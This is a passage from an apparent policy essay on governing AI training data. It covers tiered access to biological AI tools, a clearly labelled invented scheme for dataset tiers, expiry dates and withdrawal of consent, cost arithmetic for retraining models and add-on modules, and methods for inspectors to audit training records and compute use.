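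Access to the finished model can have tiers too. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) matches checks on users to the risk of each tool. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a blog post by an academic at the University of Virginia, describes the framework's four risk levels as running from tools such as a predictor of protein interactions to models trained on dangerous pathogen genomes and validated with functional data. Developers who let people query a model without downloading it can monitor its use and keep the safeguards in place.

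### Objections and replies

A secure environment for training AI costs more than one for statistical research because it needs far more computing power. AMIA warned NIH that prescriptive security standards would burden institutions that have few resources. Bloomfield and colleagues reply that Congress could pay for a shared platform and fees could cover its running costs, but they don't estimate the cost of building or running it. They argue more convincingly that few datasets would need such an environment. That argument doesn't apply to web pages, because a general-purpose developer has to screen all of them to find the few that need restricting.

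The Virginia academic adds that money alone won't solve the problem of professional credit. Promotion committees took years to start rewarding open-source software, and most still wouldn't give much credit for releasing a model under managed access. A scientist who follows the rules would therefore take on years of maintenance for little professional benefit.

Controls could weaken competition by strengthening the largest companies, which can afford licences and compliance staff. In *Data Governance in Open Source AI* (2025), Open Future argues that open-source developers need good data to reduce the concentration of power in the industry. It proposes a data commons, in which communities manage both open and restricted datasets through bodies such as data trusts. A commons could help small developers get restricted public data, but it wouldn't give them a rival's user conversations, and tiered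 controls wouldn't reduce the rival's advantage from having them.

Governments also worry about falling behind other countries. NSCEB's *Treat Biological Data as a Strategic Resource*, from a US commission on biotechnology, presents biological data as especially important for AI. EBRC (2026), a consortium of engineering biologists, replies that managed access "makes opening data safe", since agencies could combine datasets that would be too risky to pool without controls. This is persuasive for data that agencies currently keep to themselves, but managed access would add a restriction to data that scientists already post freely, which would give researchers in countries without it an advantage. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that their scheme can't work in the long run unless all the main research countries adopt similar rules.

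The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) cautions that restricting large amounts of training data would hinder research and be impractical. Biosecurity specialists also disagree about how much to restrict. Yassif, who works on biosecurity at NTI, supports tiers but says it is still unclear whether controls on human pathogen data would be enough.

The early response to COVID-19 is a good test of tiered control. Scientists shared the first genome openly on 10 January 2020, and Moderna and BioNTech were choosing vaccine candidates before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), by the same Virginia academic, notes that studies of how mutations affected the virus's spike protein might have counted as BDL-3 or BDL-4. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions during a significant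 outbreak, but in January 2020 nobody knew how significant this one would be.

A committee that has to meet before lifting restrictions would probably be too slow. The rules could instead exempt data on any newly discovered human virus for a fixed period, such as 90 days, unless the board objected. This would release some dangerous data that the board couldn't recall later, but the risk seems worth taking when laboratories need the data to design a vaccine.

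*Enforcement.* Restrictions rely on people who could profit from breaking them, and nobody can recall data once it is on the open web. Jassi Pannu, who co-wrote the framework, told Axios that developers currently have to guess which viral data to exclude. Official levels would at least give inspectors a standard to check against. *Know your scientist* argues that companies hosting biological AI tools can start adding safeguards without a new law. Under its scheme, research institutions would vouch for users, software would screen the model's outputs, and the host would look for suspicious patterns over time. This should deter outsiders, because use of the tool could be traced to a named person, but it does not address models already downloaded.

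### An illustrative scheme

The company, datasets and dates in the following example are invented. The company runs an assistant on its own servers and doesn't publish the weights. Each dataset has one label for personal sensitivity and another for danger to the public, and the stricter label determines where the company can train on the data.

| Data | Tier | Declared use | Who approves it | Training environment |
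|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web crawl, 10 trillion tokens after filtering | Personal: medium. Danger: low | General language ability for the assistant; no profiling of individuals | Data committee with a majority of outside members | Main computing cluster |
| Newspaper archive, 10 billion tokens | Personal: medium. Danger: low | Answering questions about news | The publisher, then the committee | Separate module, with the base model frozen |
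| User conversations, 1 billion tokens | Personal: high. Danger: low | Improving answers; no advertising | Each user, by opting in, then the committee | Restricted cluster; a small add-on trained with differential privacy for each account |
| Pathogen data | Personal: low. Danger: high (BDL-3) | Predicting whether vaccines will work against new strains | An outside pathogen board | Secure data environment; a separate model that can't leave |

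Most of the committee's members come from outside the developer, so the developer cannot approve its own purposes. The committee must also reject any declared use broad enough to cover every dataset, such as "improving our models." A use such as "answering questions about news" would pass this test because it is specific enough to rule out some datasets.

Each copy then gets its own expiry date.

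| Data | Raw copy | Filtered copy | Checkpoints | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web crawl | 1 year | 3 months after the weights retire | 90 days, except 100 locked for inspection until the filtered copy expires | 2 years |
| Newspaper archive | 30 days after filtering | End of the 2-year licence | 90 days | End of the licence |
| User conversations | 30 days after filtering | 1 year | 30 days | 6 months, then replaced |
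| Pathogen data | End of the approved year, unless renewed | Same | 30 days | End of the approved year, unless renewed |

The developer keeps the filtered web pages longer than it keeps the model trained on them, so that it can retrain without a withdrawn page and an inspector can check what went into the model. Once training ends, the developer locks this copy and can use it only for those two purposes. Training a different model on it requires a new approval.

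The developer can delete its raw copy of the newspaper's archive quickly because the newspaper still has the original. It keeps the raw crawl longer because someone may need to investigate what the filters wrongly removed or let through, and many of the pages will have changed or disappeared by then.

### When permission is withdrawn

*The web crawl.* Suppose the woman with the stroke blog asks for deletion a month after training ends. The developer searches for her pages and near-copies, deletes what it finds from both stored datasets, blocks her blog from future crawls and adds an output filter. It trains a new base model every year without her pages and retires the old one after two years, so traces of her text could remain in use for another 23 months. Until the old model is retired, the developer should record the text as restricted rather than destroyed.

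If the publisher ends the contract for its newspaper archive early, the developer can switch off the module the same day and then delete it, along with the filtered articles and checkpoints. The base model can stay in use. If only one journalist withdraws, the developer retrains the module without that journalist's work.

*User conversations.* A man deletes a conversation about his stroke on 2 July, the day after the company replaced its add-on. The company removes it from the training copies straight away, but its influence stays in the add-on until the next replacement on 1 January. The company could shorten the wait by replacing the add-on every month.

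*Pathogen data.* If the board withdraws its approval, the operator of the secure environment blocks access to both the data and the model. NHS England did much the same with Foresight. Here the board must also decide within a fixed period, say 60 days, whether the operator should destroy the weights, so that the model isn't "paused" indefinitely.

In each case the developer must also deal with any synthetic text it made from the withdrawn data, such as practice questions generated by the news module to train next year's assistant. The simplest rule is that synthetic text expires with the dataset it was made from, unless the publisher agreed otherwise. That will make synthetic data less attractive for training a base model, because it can't easily be removed from the model later.

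### The arithmetic

A common rule of thumb puts the number of operations needed for training at six times the number of weights times the number of tokens. For each weight and token, the computer uses about two operations to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct it. For a base model with 100 billion weights trained on 10 trillion tokens, that gives

$$6 \times 10^{11} \times 10^{13} = 6 \times 10^{24}$$

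operations. A separate module with 10 billion weights trained on 10 billion tokens needs

$$6 \times 10^{10} \times 10^{10} = 6 \times 10^{20}$$

Training the module takes one ten-thousandth as much computation as training the base model, because the module is a tenth of the size and trained on a thousandth of the data. If a chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, retraining the base model would take about 4.2 million chip-hours and cost $8.3 million, while retraining the module would take about 420 chip-hours and cost about $830. The developer could retrain the module every month of the two-year licence with about a quarter of one per cent of the computation needed to train the base model once.

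These figures assume that the developer separated the archive before training. If the developer had mixed the articles into the web data, removing them completely would mean repeating the whole training run, even though they would make up only 0.1% of the tokens.

The ratio also holds only if the module trains alone. If each token has to pass through the frozen base model as well, the base adds about four operations per weight, or $4 \times 10^{21}$ operations. Training the module then takes about $4.6 \times 10^{21}$ operations and costs about $6,400, which is still about 1/1,300 of the cost of retraining the base model.

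The module is trained on just one token per weight, compared with 100 for the base model. That is too little to learn a language from scratch, so the module has to start from weights already trained on public data. The calculation leaves out filtering, failed runs, later training stages and safety tests. The tests could easily cost more than $830, since the developer should retest the assistant whenever a module changes.

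Modules also become harder to manage as their number grows. With 100 publishers, the modules alone would hold a trillion weights, ten times as many as the base model. The developer could run only a few modules for each question, but it would have to store them all and train the router to choose between them. Separate modules therefore suit a few large suppliers much better than millions of bloggers. For bloggers, it is cheaper to handle deletions when the base model is retrained each year. If 1,000 people ask for deletion in a year, retraining after each request would cost $8.3 billion, whereas leaving all their data out of the next yearly model would add almost nothing to its cost.

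### Who could inspect it

Different inspectors would need different records. The publisher's auditor would need evidence that the developer used the archive to train only the news module. A data protection regulator would need to trace a deletion request from its arrival to the last affected copy. The pathogen board would need the secure environment's access logs and a list of everything that left it. A general auditor could check the whole scheme, provided that the developer doesn't choose the auditor and can't end the contract over an unwelcome finding.

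For each dataset, the developer would need to record its source, labels, approved use and expiry dates, along with the version of the filter and how much it removed. For each training run, it would need a log showing which documents the model saw and when. It would also need a register of the models and synthetic data derived from each dataset, and proof of each deletion.

Existing proposals cover some of this. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) suggests that developers report their training datasets, access controls, versions and backups. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on Documentation of AI datasets* (2025) plans standard templates for documenting datasets and models. The templates would make companies easier to compare, but they are for public documents, and an inspector also needs logs that would be unsafe to publish.

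Records can be false, so an inspector should test some of them. Hausenloy and colleagues discuss "proof of training data", a way to check whether a declared dataset produced a model. The inspector starts from a saved checkpoint, repeats the training on the declared data and checks whether the result is close enough to the next checkpoint. With 100 evenly spaced checkpoints, repeating one interval takes 1% of the original computation, or about $83,000 at the prices above.

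If the developer had used undeclared data in five of the 100 intervals, a single random check would have a 5% chance of finding it. Twenty random checks would have about a 68% chance but would take a fifth of the compute used to train the model. An inspector would do better to choose some intervals based on other evidence, such as a whistleblower's report or a sudden jump in the model's ability.

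Deletion complicates these checks because once the developer has erased the stroke blog, nobody can exactly repeat the part of training that included it. The developer can keep a digital fingerprint of the page, a short code calculated from the text that can't be used to reconstruct it. An inspector can then see which document is missing and match it to a deletion request, but can't confirm what the document contained. If thousands of pages disappear from one interval just before an inspection, the inspector should ask to see the deletion requests.

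None of these measures would reveal a second model trained secretly on a copied dataset, but the developer's computing bills might. If its chips ran for 5 million hours and the declared training accounts for 4.2 million, the developer should have to explain the other 800,000.
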